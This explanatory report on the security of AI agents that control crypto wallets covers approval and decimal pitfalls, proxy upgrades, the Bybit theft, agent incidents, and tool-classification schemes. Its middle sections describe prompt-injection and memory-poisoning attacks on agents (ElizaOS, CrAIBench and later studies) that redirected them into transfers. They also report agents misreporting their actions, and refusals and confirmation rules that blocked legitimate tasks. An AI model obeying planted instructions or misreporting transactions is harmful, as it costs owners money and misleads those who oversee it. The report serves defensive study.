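| upgradeToAndCall(new code, data) | The contract switches to new code, which can run a function immediately | Later calls to the same address run the new code, whoever makes them |
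| multicall(list of calls) | Whatever the calls in the list change | Whatever the calls in the list permit |

Yin's formal model of wallet operations specifies which parts of a wallet's position change in a transfer or a swap, but it does not specify whether an arbitrary contract call will leave the wallet holding a different asset. For example, calling withdraw on the contract for WETH, a token version of ether, turns the tokens back into ether, while a read-only call changes nothing.

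An approval moves no tokens, yet it can lead to a much larger loss than a payment. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines `approve` as letting the spender withdraw repeatedly up to a total amount. At any moment, the spender can take up to the remaining allowance or the wallet's balance, whichever is smaller. If a wallet holds 5,000 USDC, an allowance of 100 USDC puts 100 at risk, and the maximum allowance puts all 5,000 at risk. If another 20,000 USDC arrives next month, the smaller allowance still puts only 100 at risk, but the maximum allowance now puts 25,000 at risk.

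The maximum allowance, 2^256 − 1, is a 78-digit number, so withdrawals will never use it up. Many applications request it so that the user has to approve only once. The test suite for wallet safeguards in *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) includes unlimited approvals in both harmless and harmful scenarios. In one set, the agent grants an unlimited approval to a trusted exchange and makes a swap. In another, the approval goes to an attacker, who later empties the wallet. Because the allowance is the same size in both cases, the spender's address is what distinguishes them.

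An owner can revoke an approval by setting the allowance to zero, provided the spender has not already used it. Reducing the allowance is riskier. If the owner lowers it from 100 USDC to 50, a spender who notices the pending transaction can take 100 before it goes through and another 50 afterwards. Vogelsteller and Buterin therefore advise wallets to set the allowance to zero before setting a new amount, so that the owner can first check whether the spender has taken anything.

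Ethereum's *ERC-721 Non-Fungible Token Standard* has no allowance amounts, because each NFT is unique. An owner can approve an address for one NFT or, with setApprovalForAll, for every NFT they hold in that contract. The *Vyper ERC-721 Contract Walkthrough* compares setApprovalForAll to a power of attorney. Ethereum's *ERC-6464*, which proposes narrower permissions, calls it an unnecessarily broad risk that many phishing attacks have exploited. Calling the function with false as its second argument revokes the permission, so a rule that blocked setApprovalForAll by name would also stop owners from revoking access.

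Under Ethereum's *ERC-173 Contract Ownership Standard*, a single call transfers ownership of a contract, and the new owner doesn't have to accept it. If the argument is the zero address, the contract no longer has an owner. An owner may do this deliberately to reassure users that nobody has special powers, but a mistyped address can have much the same result. Under *ERC-8023*, a more recent Ethereum proposal, the old owner would start the transfer and confirm it after an optional delay, and the new owner would have to accept it.

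OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used contract code, has a function for batching calls, listed in Tessl's *npm openzeppelin contracts upgradeable* as `multicall(bytes[] data)`. Its argument is a list of byte strings, each with its own selector and arguments. A check that reads only the outer call can detect the batch but not what it contains. Coinbase's `send_calls` has the same problem. In one of Ghosh's scenarios, an otherwise legitimate swap contains a small hidden transfer to an attacker. A decoder has to open every inner call, including those in nested batches.

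A call's effect can also depend on the calls made before it. In another of Ghosh's scenarios, an agent tries to claim free tokens from a giveaway. It first grants an unlimited approval and then calls a function named `claim`, which uses the approval to take the wallet's tokens. A reviewer who looked only at the second call might see nothing wrong.

### When the units are wrong

Token contracts record amounts in whole units. Under the ERC-20 standard, the number of decimals is optional information that helps applications display an amount. Transfers don't use it, so the contract can't check whether the caller used the right number of decimals.

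For USDC, with six decimals, the correct amount is

100 × 10^6 = 100,000,000 units.

A model that assumes 18 decimals, which Hgraph gives as the figure for most tokens, gets

100 × 10^18 = 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 units.

The USDC contract would read this as 100 trillion USDC. If the call is a transfer, it reverts because the balance is too small, so the agent loses only the network fee.

This protection depends on the size of the mistake. Using eight decimals, which is correct for WBTC, gives 10,000,000,000 units, or 10,000 USDC. A wallet with 50,000 USDC would send that amount without an error. The protection also varies between tokens. The standard says only that a transfer "should" revert if the balance is too low, and that callers must handle a function that returns "false" instead. In that case the transaction can count as successful even though no tokens moved.

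The same mistake in an approval usually goes through. The standard doesn't require approve to compare the amount with the balance, and an owner may have good reason to approve a payment before the money arrives. The contract records an allowance of 100 trillion USDC and reports success. The spender can then take all the USDC in the wallet, just as with the maximum allowance. A check that looks only for the maximum, 2^256 − 1, would miss this.

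Mistakes in the other direction cause underpayments. UNI, the token of the Uniswap exchange, has 18 decimals. If an agent assumes six decimals when it sends 100 UNI, it transfers one ten-billionth of a UNI. The wallet loses almost nothing, but the agent may tell its owner that it has paid the bill.

### Code behind the address

The arguments in a transaction describe only the first call. The contract that receives that call can call a second contract, which can call a third. In the lending deposit described earlier, for example, the service's contract collects the approved tokens by calling transferFrom on the token's contract. Someone who decodes the deposit sees only the call to the service's function, and has to know or inspect the contract's code to find the transferFrom call.

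Ghosh's attacks use contracts whose function names and arguments could be the same as those of a genuine service. In one attack, the agent sends ether to what appears to be a bridge, and the contract forwards it to the attacker. In another, an exchange contract quotes a fair price but pays out only 1% of the quoted amount.

When one contract calls another, the called contract normally runs its own code on its own stored data. Ethereum's delegatecall instruction instead runs the called contract's code on the calling contract's data and money. That code can change anything the calling contract has stored, so it must be as trustworthy as the calling contract's own code.

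Delegatecall makes upgradeable contracts possible. Users call a proxy, a small contract that holds the balances and the address of a separate logic contract. The proxy passes the calldata on with delegatecall, which runs the logic contract's code and saves the results in the proxy. To upgrade the system, an administrator changes the stored address. *ERC-1967* gives the USDC contract, used in the payment to Alice, as an example of a proxy. The code that carries out the payment is therefore at a different address from the one in the agent's tool call, and an administrator can replace that code.

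Long-lived approvals are riskier when the spender is a proxy whose code can be changed. An allowance is tied to the spender's address, so it survives any change to the code there. An agent that grants a proxy an unlimited approval is trusting the code it can inspect today, every later version, and the people who choose those versions.

The effect of a call also depends on who makes it. OpenZeppelin's *Proxies* describes a transparent proxy, in which upgradeToAndCall replaces the code only if the administrator calls it. If anyone else calls it, the proxy forwards the calldata to the logic contract like any other call. In another type, many proxies look up their code through one shared contract, called a beacon, so a single transaction can upgrade all of them. A list of the contracts affected by an upgrade may therefore have to include some that do not appear in the arguments.

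An administrator can usually undo an upgrade with another upgrade, as Arbitrum did after its rescue of the stolen ether. But in OpenZeppelin's newer design, the upgrade function is part of the logic contract, so if the new code leaves it out, nobody can upgrade the contract again. OpenZeppelin includes a check against doing this by accident, although it describes ways around the check. The call's arguments include the address of the new code but not the code itself.

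### Allowances without a transaction

An agent can grant an allowance without sending a transaction or paying a fee. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) proposed a token function called permit, for which the owner signs a message specifying the owner, spender, amount, nonce and deadline. Anyone can submit the message to the token's contract, which checks the signature and records the allowance. The spender can then collect the tokens with transferFrom.

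Lundfall wanted to let people use tokens without owning ether. But whoever receives a signed permit can decide when to submit it, and its deadline can be so distant that it effectively never expires. Until it is submitted, the owner's allowances on the chain don't change. An owner who regrets signing can cancel the permit by signing another with the same nonce and an amount of zero, provided the token contract processes that one first.

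Some tokens don't let the signer choose the size of the allowance. DAI, a stablecoin whose permit function is older than the standard, accepts only a yes or no in place of an amount, and a yes sets the allowance to the maximum.

Like the x402 authorisations described earlier, permits bypass safeguards that check only transactions. Ghosh lists them among the things the *Proof-Gated Signing* system does not cover. By the time a permit appears in a transaction, someone else is sending it and the agent's wallet can no longer refuse to sign. The wallet has to decode the message before signing and treat it as an approval, even if the agent asked for a signature rather than a contract call.

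### The Bybit theft

Experienced people can misread a transaction too. In the February 2025 Bybit theft, several of the exchange's staff approved the transaction that gave attackers control of its wallet. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the transaction was supposed to be a routine transfer from an offline wallet to one connected to the internet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

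Bybit used a wallet from a company called Safe, which required at least three people to sign. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and had found no compromise of Bybit's infrastructure. The code replaced the transaction just before the staff signed it.

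Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain how the replacement worked in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. A transaction from a Safe wallet includes a recipient, an amount, calldata and a field called operation. The wallet makes a normal call if operation is 0 and uses delegatecall if it is 1. The attackers set it to 1 and made their own contract the recipient.

The calldata decoded as a transfer of zero tokens, but in the attackers' contract, the function named transfer instead copied its first argument, an address, into the first slot of storage. Because of the delegatecall, this was the storage of Bybit's wallet, a proxy that used that slot to store the address of the code it ran. The call therefore replaced the wallet's code with the attackers' code. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* found that this code had functions for withdrawing all the wallet's ether and tokens.

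The attackers changed several fields, but the other changes would have been harmless if the operation field had not been set to 1, which specifies a delegatecall. As a normal call, the same calldata would have changed a storage slot in the attackers' own contract and would not have affected Bybit's funds. A rule that ranked transactions by amount would have put this one at the bottom, because it sent no ether and appeared to send no tokens.

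It is less clear what the staff could have noticed. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's website showed them the transfer they expected. A signing device could have shown the real fields, including the 1, but the calldata would have appeared as a string of bytes. Bybit had also used delegatecall for a genuine token transfer the month before, so the 1 might not have looked suspicious even to someone who checked it.

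Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet without delegatecall might have prevented the theft, because its requests would have been easier to read. They also think a separate service that checked transactions against a fixed policy might have helped. Both ideas suit agents quite well. Few of the tasks people give an agent require it to run a stranger's code on its own wallet, so a developer can usually leave delegatecall out of the tool.

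### State drift

Ghosh uses the term state drift for changes in the chain between when someone checks a transaction and when it executes. Drift can make a transaction harmful even if the check was correct, because the contract, the token or the price can change while the calldata stays the same.

The simplest example is an upgrade. An agent wants to use an exchange contract with low fees, and a check of its code finds nothing wrong. Before a block includes the agent's transaction, the contract's administrator replaces the code with a version that keeps the money.

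Token fees can also change. Some tokens deduct a percentage from every transfer, at a rate the token's owner sets. If an agent sends Alice 100 tokens at a rate of 1%, she receives 99. If the owner raises the rate to 90% before the payment executes, she receives 10. The agent's wallet loses 100 tokens in both cases, so a limit on what leaves the wallet wouldn't detect the change. An independent audit found a related mistake in Ghosh's first draft, which treated the amount in the calldata as the amount the payee received.

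Prices move all the time, and other traders can move them on purpose. Suppose an exchange contract holds 1,000,000 USDC and 400 WETH. Many such contracts set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant, here at 400 million. Ignoring fees, if an agent deposits 10,000 USDC, it receives 3.96 WETH, which leaves 1,010,000 USDC and 396.04 WETH in the contract.

Because pending transactions are public, traders can profit by trading ahead of them, as Algithami notes. If a trader buys WETH with 100,000 USDC just before the agent's swap, the contract then holds 1,100,000 USDC and 363.64 WETH. The agent's 10,000 USDC now buys only 3.28 WETH, about 17% less than it would have without the trader's purchase. The trader then sells the WETH back for a profit of roughly 1,740 USDC. This is called a sandwich attack because the trader trades both before and after the victim.

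In this case, an argument requiring a minimum of 3.9 WETH would have made the swap revert, like the Uniswap trade described earlier. If the agent sets the minimum to zero, perhaps to get rid of an error message, it accepts any price. Most functions have no such argument, though. A standard token transfer can't require that Alice receive at least 99 tokens or that the contract's code be the same as an hour ago. Ghosh's system adds such conditions to the whole wallet.

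Drift can happen without an attacker, for example when a second agent spends from the same wallet or an approval runs out. Yin points out that conditions such as a sufficient balance have to hold when the agent broadcasts the transaction, so checking them only during planning is not enough. Human approval can make the problem worse. If someone takes 20 minutes to review a swap, the price they approved may be 20 minutes old.

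### What each source of information can show

The name call_contract doesn't indicate what type of effect a call will have, unlike the names of narrow tools such as get_portfolio and send. Anyone who ranks the call's severity by name alone therefore has to assume the most severe effect.

If the software has the right description of the contract and the right number of decimals, it can decode a call's arguments to identify the function, the recipient or spender, the nominal amount and any minimum price or deadline. For a well-known token such as USDC, this is often enough to work out the maximum loss. A transfer of 100 USDC costs the wallet at most 100 USDC plus the network fee, whatever its balance, and the software can recognise an unlimited approval even if the wallet is empty.

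Other facts are available only from the chain, including the wallet's balance, its existing allowances, the code behind a proxy, a token's current fee and the price on an exchange. The importance of an ownership transfer also depends on the chain, because the same function and argument could hand over an abandoned test contract that may not matter at all or a vault that holds a company's savings. Simulating the call can reveal many of these facts at once, but the results can go out of date before the transaction executes.

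None of this information shows whether the user wanted the transaction. Yin argues that no software layer can decide that while the agent is running. Software can show the user the exact effect in advance and then produce either that effect or none, but the user still has to notice if the address belongs to a different Alice from the one they intended.

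## How agents come to send harmful transactions

An agent may send a harmful transaction because it gets an amount wrong, acts on outdated information or follows instructions that an attacker planted. Someone may also take over its controls or steal its key. The fault can lie with the model, the software around it or the person who set it up, and often with more than one of them.

If an ordinary trading program would have failed in the same way, a better language model probably wouldn't have prevented the loss. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and make payments, distinguishes autonomous financial agents from traditional trading bots. The bots follow fixed rules, while the agents use a language model to plan their own transactions and carry them out without a person approving each one.

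The known cases can't be used to estimate how often agents send harmful transactions. Most became public because the loss was large or strange, or because the operator chose to write about it, and nobody counts the transactions that go well.

### Lobstar Wilde and the wrong amount

On February 22, 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all of its LOBSTAR tokens, about 52.4 million. The stranger had asked it on X for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth about $320, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment.

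Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had launched the agent days earlier with a wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access to trading services. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent then began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money.

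The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misread request. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (writing as pashpashpash), gives a different explanation. The agent's session had crashed because a tool name was longer than 200 characters. OpenClaw prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but it had no such step for a crash. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

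The agent recovered its habit of giving tokens away, but not the knowledge that it already owned 5% of the supply. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It assumed it had just bought all of them, and it sent them all.

Another explanation, inferred by an outsider, is that the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens and got the decimals wrong by a factor of 1,000. In support of this, 52,439 tokens were worth roughly $440 at the most widely quoted price, which isn't far from the value of 4 SOL. But a decimal error would have matched the wallet's entire balance only by coincidence, and Pash's explanation doesn't require that coincidence.

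Reports also disagree about the size of the loss. The agent's own post, quoted in ForkLog (2026), put it at "a quarter million dollars". It also said the agent had tried to send four dollars, so it isn't a very reliable source. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and the OECD entry both give $441,000, and Pash rounds the figure to $450,000.

These larger figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the market price of about $0.0084 each. Nobody could have sold 52 million tokens at that price, because such a large sale pushes the price down. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of the quoted value. The price later rose enough that the same tokens would have been worth almost $550,000.

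A spending limit in dollars would have to use one of these prices. The choice would hardly have mattered here, since even $40,000 is 125 times the intended gift.

The model, the software and the operator all contributed to the transfer. At the market price, $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 tokens, so the agent could have detected that 52 million was far too many. The software lost the agent's context, and nothing stopped a transfer of the full balance. Pash was running an older version of OpenClaw and says the bug behind the crash has apparently since been fixed. According to SolanaFloor, Pash had also written that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do.

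A badly programmed fixed-rule tipping bot could also send its whole balance, but the first test would probably reveal the mistake. Lobstar Wilde had already made several gifts of the right size. That record was no longer a useful guide to its behavior once it lost its memory, and neither the agent nor Pash noticed that anything important was missing.

Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt, though HODL FM found no public confirmation. The attention did benefit the agent, whose wallet collected fees from LOBSTAR trading and held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

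### Repeated transactions and stale information

Public incidents like this one provide little evidence about everyday faults. Yin records more routine activity at a wallet service where agents act on the operator's own money. The record covers 108 operations on eight blockchains since April 7, 2026, including 35 trades, 27 transfers between chains, 16 swaps and 12 ordinary transfers.

The clearest financial mistake happened on April 30, when a scheduled agent was supposed to swap 200 USDT for bitcoin, as it did once a day. The software that signs and sends transactions reported that the swap had failed, so the agent tried again. Both swaps went through, three minutes apart, for a total of 400 USDT. The user presumably received bitcoin for both, so the harm was an unwanted purchase and a second set of fees.

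The nonce couldn't prevent the second swap, because that swap was a new transaction with its own nonce. Yin had already fixed the signing software after an earlier near miss, but the scheduled agent still assumed that "failed" meant the first swap had not gone through. It now has to check the chain for the first attempt before making a second.

Yin sorts the system's faults into nine classes. The last column of this table is inferred from how each fault works and is not in Yin's record.

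| Fault | What went wrong | Could a fixed-rule bot fail this way? |
|---|---|---|
| False success | A node returned an identifier for a transaction that never spread through the network | Yes |
| False failure | The transaction went through after the software had stopped checking | Yes |
| Skipped preview | The software read the word "false" in the confirmation field as a yes | Yes |
| Wrong wallet | The agent chose a wallet without the necessary funds | Less likely, if its settings name the wallet |
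| No route | No single bridge connected the two assets | Yes |
| Old balance | A stored balance lagged behind the chain | Yes |
| Stale conclusion | The agent repeated an earlier conclusion after the facts had changed | Rarely |
| Half-finished order | An exchange cancelled an order but rejected its replacement | Yes |
| Duplicate request | An outside service delivered the same request twice | Yes |

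Some of these faults prevent a transaction instead of causing a harmful one. If no bridge covers a route, for example, the money stays where it is. The skipped preview was more dangerous. Some MCP clients send the value "false" as text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true. The code could therefore accept an unconfirmed request as confirmed, even though the rule correctly required confirmation.

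A day after the repeated swap, an outside service asked an agent to rebalance a portfolio. The agent started work, but a server between them wrongly returned an error, so the service sent a duplicate request eight seconds later. Yin fixed this by having the system store each request for 30 seconds and answer any copy with the original response. Payment companies already use similar methods, which suggests this problem has little to do with language models.

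Outdated conclusions are much more relevant to harmful transactions. In Yin's example, an agent decided that the user had no Hyperliquid account and kept saying so after the cause of the problem was gone. A conventional program would normally look up the account again, but the agent gave more weight to its earlier statement, which was still in the conversation, than to the current facts.

Mao and colleagues suggest putting expiry dates on an agent's memories and requiring the agent to refresh them before high-value decisions. This would help with Yin's example, but it might not have helped Lobstar Wilde, which read its current balance correctly but lacked the balance from before its purchase.

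Caution can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Of 87 recorded runs by the scheduled buyer, 28 succeeded, 28 ended with the agent referring the matter to a person, 21 ended in an error, and 10 ended in a safety stop. Yin reports no duplicate transactions among these runs, apparently not counting the April swap.

Yin's record includes the total number of operations but not a failure rate. Yin confirms that each class of fault occurred but doesn't say how many times, and suspects that some early incidents went unrecorded. Outsiders can't check the record because the transaction identifiers are private, as publishing them would expose the operator's wallets.

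### Messages that an agent takes as instructions

The cases described so far involved no attacker. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a 2025 paper by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, studies attacks on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, bots built with ElizaOS collectively managed more than $25 million.

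The researchers gave a bot an X account and an Ethereum wallet. In the first attack, someone replied to the bot and asked for 0.001 ETH. The bot sent the money, first on a test network and then on Ethereum itself. ElizaOS had hidden the private key from the model, but this didn't prevent the transfer because the model controlled when the wallet software used the key.

The researchers stopped this attack with a basic defence, marking posts from X as outside data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them. This defence failed when the attacker could change the bot's memory instead.

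ElizaOS stored conversations from all its users and applications in a shared memory. The researchers used the chat service Discord to plant a false record of earlier events in that memory. When another user later asked the bot on X to make a transfer, it sent the funds to the attacker's address. The user's request was legitimate, and the user had no way of seeing the false record. The transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost real money.

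Both attacks deceived the model, but the second was much worse because the software let a stranger's messages influence another user's payment. A fixed-rule bot wouldn't treat a social media post as a command, but false information could still mislead it. Patlan and colleagues warn that attackers could use many fake accounts to make a token seem popular. That would also work against a simple program that trades on social media sentiment.

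### How often the attacks worked in CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built a test suite called CrAIBench to measure these risks. It contains 166 tasks and 685 attack cases involving transfers, trading, NFTs and votes in blockchain organisations. An attack counts as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted, which might be buying a different token or changing a vote, so not every success is a theft.

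In the main test, four models attempted 135 multi-step tasks. The researchers planted the attacker's text in a tool's output or in the agent's memory. They also tried three sets of standing instructions: a default version, one with security warnings, and one that required the user's confirmation before a transaction. The table combines the results for all three sets of instructions and all task groups.

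| Model | Success of attacks through tool output | Success of attacks through memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 55% |

The strongest model resisted almost every attack through tool output but still followed more than half of the instructions planted in its memory. Patlan and colleagues think this is because a false memory looks like part of the agent's own trusted history, whereas instructions in a web page or a price feed look out of place.

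The memory figures apply only once the attacker has planted the text. The researchers put it directly into the material the model received, so 55% is not the chance that an attack works from start to finish. The ElizaOS experiment showed that an attacker could plant a memory in one product, but it didn't measure how often this would work.

Security warnings and confirmations helped somewhat. On the trading tasks, memory attacks against Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 74% of the time with the default instructions, 57% with the warnings and 36% with the confirmation rule. When there was no attack, the confirmation rule reduced the number of tasks Claude completed from 74 to 61 out of 78, and the number GPT-4o completed from 68 to 11. These drops are probably larger than they would be in practice, since the test doesn't seem to have included a user who could answer the agent's requests for confirmation.

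Further training worked far better. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and on 3,000 harmless tasks. The success rate of 121 attacks against single-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. Without an attack, the model completed 87.1% of the tasks, slightly more than before the training.

This is an impressive result, but the tasks were short and the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test. An attacker who knew about the training could try a different kind. Patlan and colleagues also suggest a fixed list of approved recipients, or confirmation through a separate channel such as a phone. Both would make the agent less convenient, and an attacker who could edit the list could bypass it.

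### What later tests found

The models in CrAIBench date from 2024 and early 2025. In October 2026, Ghosh ran a small test of wallet agents with Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model. Each model attempted ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions.

Most of the attacks failed. Both models ignored a false address in an invoice and a promotion for a fake trading pool. Neither paid a fake fee, although Haiku avoided it by refusing the whole task. Opus also refused a giveaway designed to drain the wallet and a request to transfer ownership of a contract. Haiku reported trying to comply with both.

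Both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge that they found in the documentation. They were still following the user's request to move money through a bridge, but the documentation listed the wrong one. A careful person might make the same mistake, and so would a fixed-rule bot if its programmer copied the address from that page.

In total, the two models went along with 4 of the 12 attacks. Twelve attacks are too few to give a reliable rate, and Ghosh told the agents that they were working on a test system, which may have made them more careful. Still, the results suggest that newer models are better at recognising obvious attempts to redirect them than at checking whether a plausible service is genuine.

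Research on coding assistants supports this. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with two models each. Outside text rarely caused an assistant to rewrite its own memory files. When the researchers put malicious instructions in those files themselves, the attacks succeeded in an average of 23% of trials for GPT-5.2, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7, 60% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

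The averages combine attacks with very different success rates. Opus never followed an instruction to expose a private key, but in nine out of ten trials it followed one to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. The second instruction looked like a normal part of setting up a project. A note that a supplier has changed its payment address might look just as ordinary to a wallet agent.

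Opus also tended to leave malicious instructions in the files even when it refused to follow them. After two different attacks in sequence, both sets of instructions were still there in 93% of trials on average. A weaker model that used the same files later might then obey the instructions, for example if the operator switched to a cheaper model.

The design of an agent's memory system seems to affect how easily an attacker can plant a false memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that one attack method planted false preferences in nearly 100% of attempts against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when the models used a tool to save memories. Another method succeeded less than 5% of the time. Memories meant to make the agent take an action later were harder to plant. In one memory system, the false memories came up in 90–95% of related requests but only 3–8% of unrelated ones, so testing an agent on random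 tasks could easily miss them.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious message in a tool's output and let the agent, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, continue with ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work. The message caused harmful behaviour in at least one later session in 15–46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. When the researchers tailored the message to each system, the range rose to 30–71%.

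A longer history weakened the attacks, because the many harmless memories diluted the malicious one. With about 50 earlier conversations in memory, one system never behaved harmfully in later sessions, while another still did in 45% of runs. Agents with similar models can therefore pose quite different risks.

These three studies didn't involve cryptocurrency and used different tasks from CrAIBench, so their rates aren't directly comparable with CrAIBench's. They do show that the problem persists in models newer than those Patlan and colleagues tested.

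### Stolen controls and leaked keys

An attacker who can control an agent directly can make it send money without deceiving it. According to HODL FM, someone broke into the dashboard of aixbt, an AI trading bot, in March 2025 and used the dashboard to prompt the bot to send money. The bot sent 55.5 ETH, then worth about $106,000.

The model seems to have worked as designed, since the instruction came through a channel reserved for its operators. The dashboard's security failed, and a conventional trading bot with a withdrawal button on its dashboard would have been just as exposed. In either case, capping withdrawals or requiring a second person to approve large ones could have limited the damage.

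Seized controls or leaked keys were also the problem at Owockibot in February 2026 and Bankr in May 2026. A leaked key is harder to contain than a stolen dashboard password, because the thief can sign transactions on another computer and bypass the agent. Better model training can't stop this, and neither can checks that run only in the agent's software. Limits coded into a smart-contract wallet would still apply if the stolen key were a session key.

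The largest recent theft involving an AI tool was at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

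The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The hijacking was one step in a longer operation, so counting the whole $6.3 billion as a loss caused by an AI agent would be misleading. But a company that gives an AI tool access to its internal systems also gives attackers another way in, even if the tool has no wallet of its own.

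## Sorting tools into tiers by type of effect

The owner of a wallet agent can sort the agent's tools in advance by what they do, then treat every call to a given tool the same way instead of judging each call as it arrives. The simplest ranking has four tiers.

| Tier | Wallet example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | get_portfolio, or a balanceOf call | The chain doesn't change, but the agent may act on what it has read |
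| Reversible write | Converting ether into WETH | The owner can convert it back and loses only the fees |
| Transfer of value | send, or a transfer call | The owner loses the amount sent unless someone returns it |
| Change of permissions or ownership | approve, setApprovalForAll or transferOwnership | Someone else can take assets or use administrator powers later |

Permission changes are in the top tier because the loss can be far larger than any amount in the call. This order doesn't always hold, since an allowance of 100 USDC for a well-known exchange is less dangerous than a transfer of the wallet's entire balance. The second tier has few actions on a blockchain because most writes either move assets or give someone rights over them.

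### Function and access

In January 2025 the US standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop on how to classify agents' tools, with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven possible approaches and sets out a taxonomy for two of them.

One taxonomy sorts tools by function. Perception tools gather information, for example by searching the internet. Reasoning tools help the agent plan, calculate or remember. Action tools affect something outside the agent. A wallet counts as an action tool, but NIST lists it under "authentication", together with logins and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots). That label fits a wallet much better when it is used to prove who its user is than when it is used to pay out money.

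The other taxonomy combines what a tool may do with where it does it. These are NIST's examples:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up documents in a set collection | Using one application's interface | A coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

In this grid, a send tool with a fixed list of recipients would be a constrained write, while call_contract would be an unconstrained one. A public blockchain belongs in the untrusted row, because anyone can deploy a contract there or give a token a misleading name.

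The grid improves on the four tiers by separating reads from trusted sources and reads from untrusted ones. A tool that fetches a web page changes nothing, but it can deliver an attacker's instructions to an agent that also has a wallet. But the grid treats a payment and an unlimited approval alike, since both are writes.

NIST also describes a risk-based approach, which would sort tools by how severe the possible harms are, whether the effects linger or compound, and whether they are reversible. These criteria are closer to what a wallet owner needs to know. But NIST didn't turn them into a taxonomy, and it notes that each depends on how people deploy the tool. Some participants wanted to combine several taxonomies.

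### What 177,000 public tools can do

The largest attempt to apply the functional taxonomy comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The institute's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 tools from public MCP servers into perception, reasoning and action. Developers published the servers between November 2024 and February 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, or Smithery, a directory of MCP servers.

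Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each tool to a category based on the tool's name, description and inputs, along with a summary of the server. It didn't see the tools in use. People with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled a sample without seeing Claude's answers, and their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time.

That level of agreement is good enough to measure trends across thousands of tools. It would be less reassuring for a single wallet, where about one label in five might be disputed. Some of the disagreements may be the raters' mistakes, and confusing a calculator with a search tool matters less than confusing a balance check with a payment.

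Action tools made up only 36% of the collection, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

Downloads count installations rather than tool calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one popular search tool and nine write tools that nobody uses, its downloads still count mostly as action. The 65% is therefore better evidence of what developers enable agents to do than of what agents actually do.

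To estimate the stakes, Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The database includes a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation, based on workers' answers to a survey question about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein matched each tool to a work task and then to an occupation, and counted scores from 50 to 75 as medium stakes and scores above 75 as high stakes.

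Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with far more action tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

The score describes the occupation, not the tool. A tool that cancels an unfilled order and one that sells a client's whole portfolio would get the same score if both supported the same financial job. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with less important parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The matching is also uncertain, because human raters agreed with Claude on the broad area of work for only 74% of tools. The scores could help a regulator decide which industries to watch, but they can't be used to rank the tools in a wallet.

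### Levels of payment autonomy

Stein's classification of payment servers is more useful for this purpose. It has five levels.

| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Show information, such as invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, without making the payment |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
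| 4 | Pay directly, for example with a blockchain transaction |

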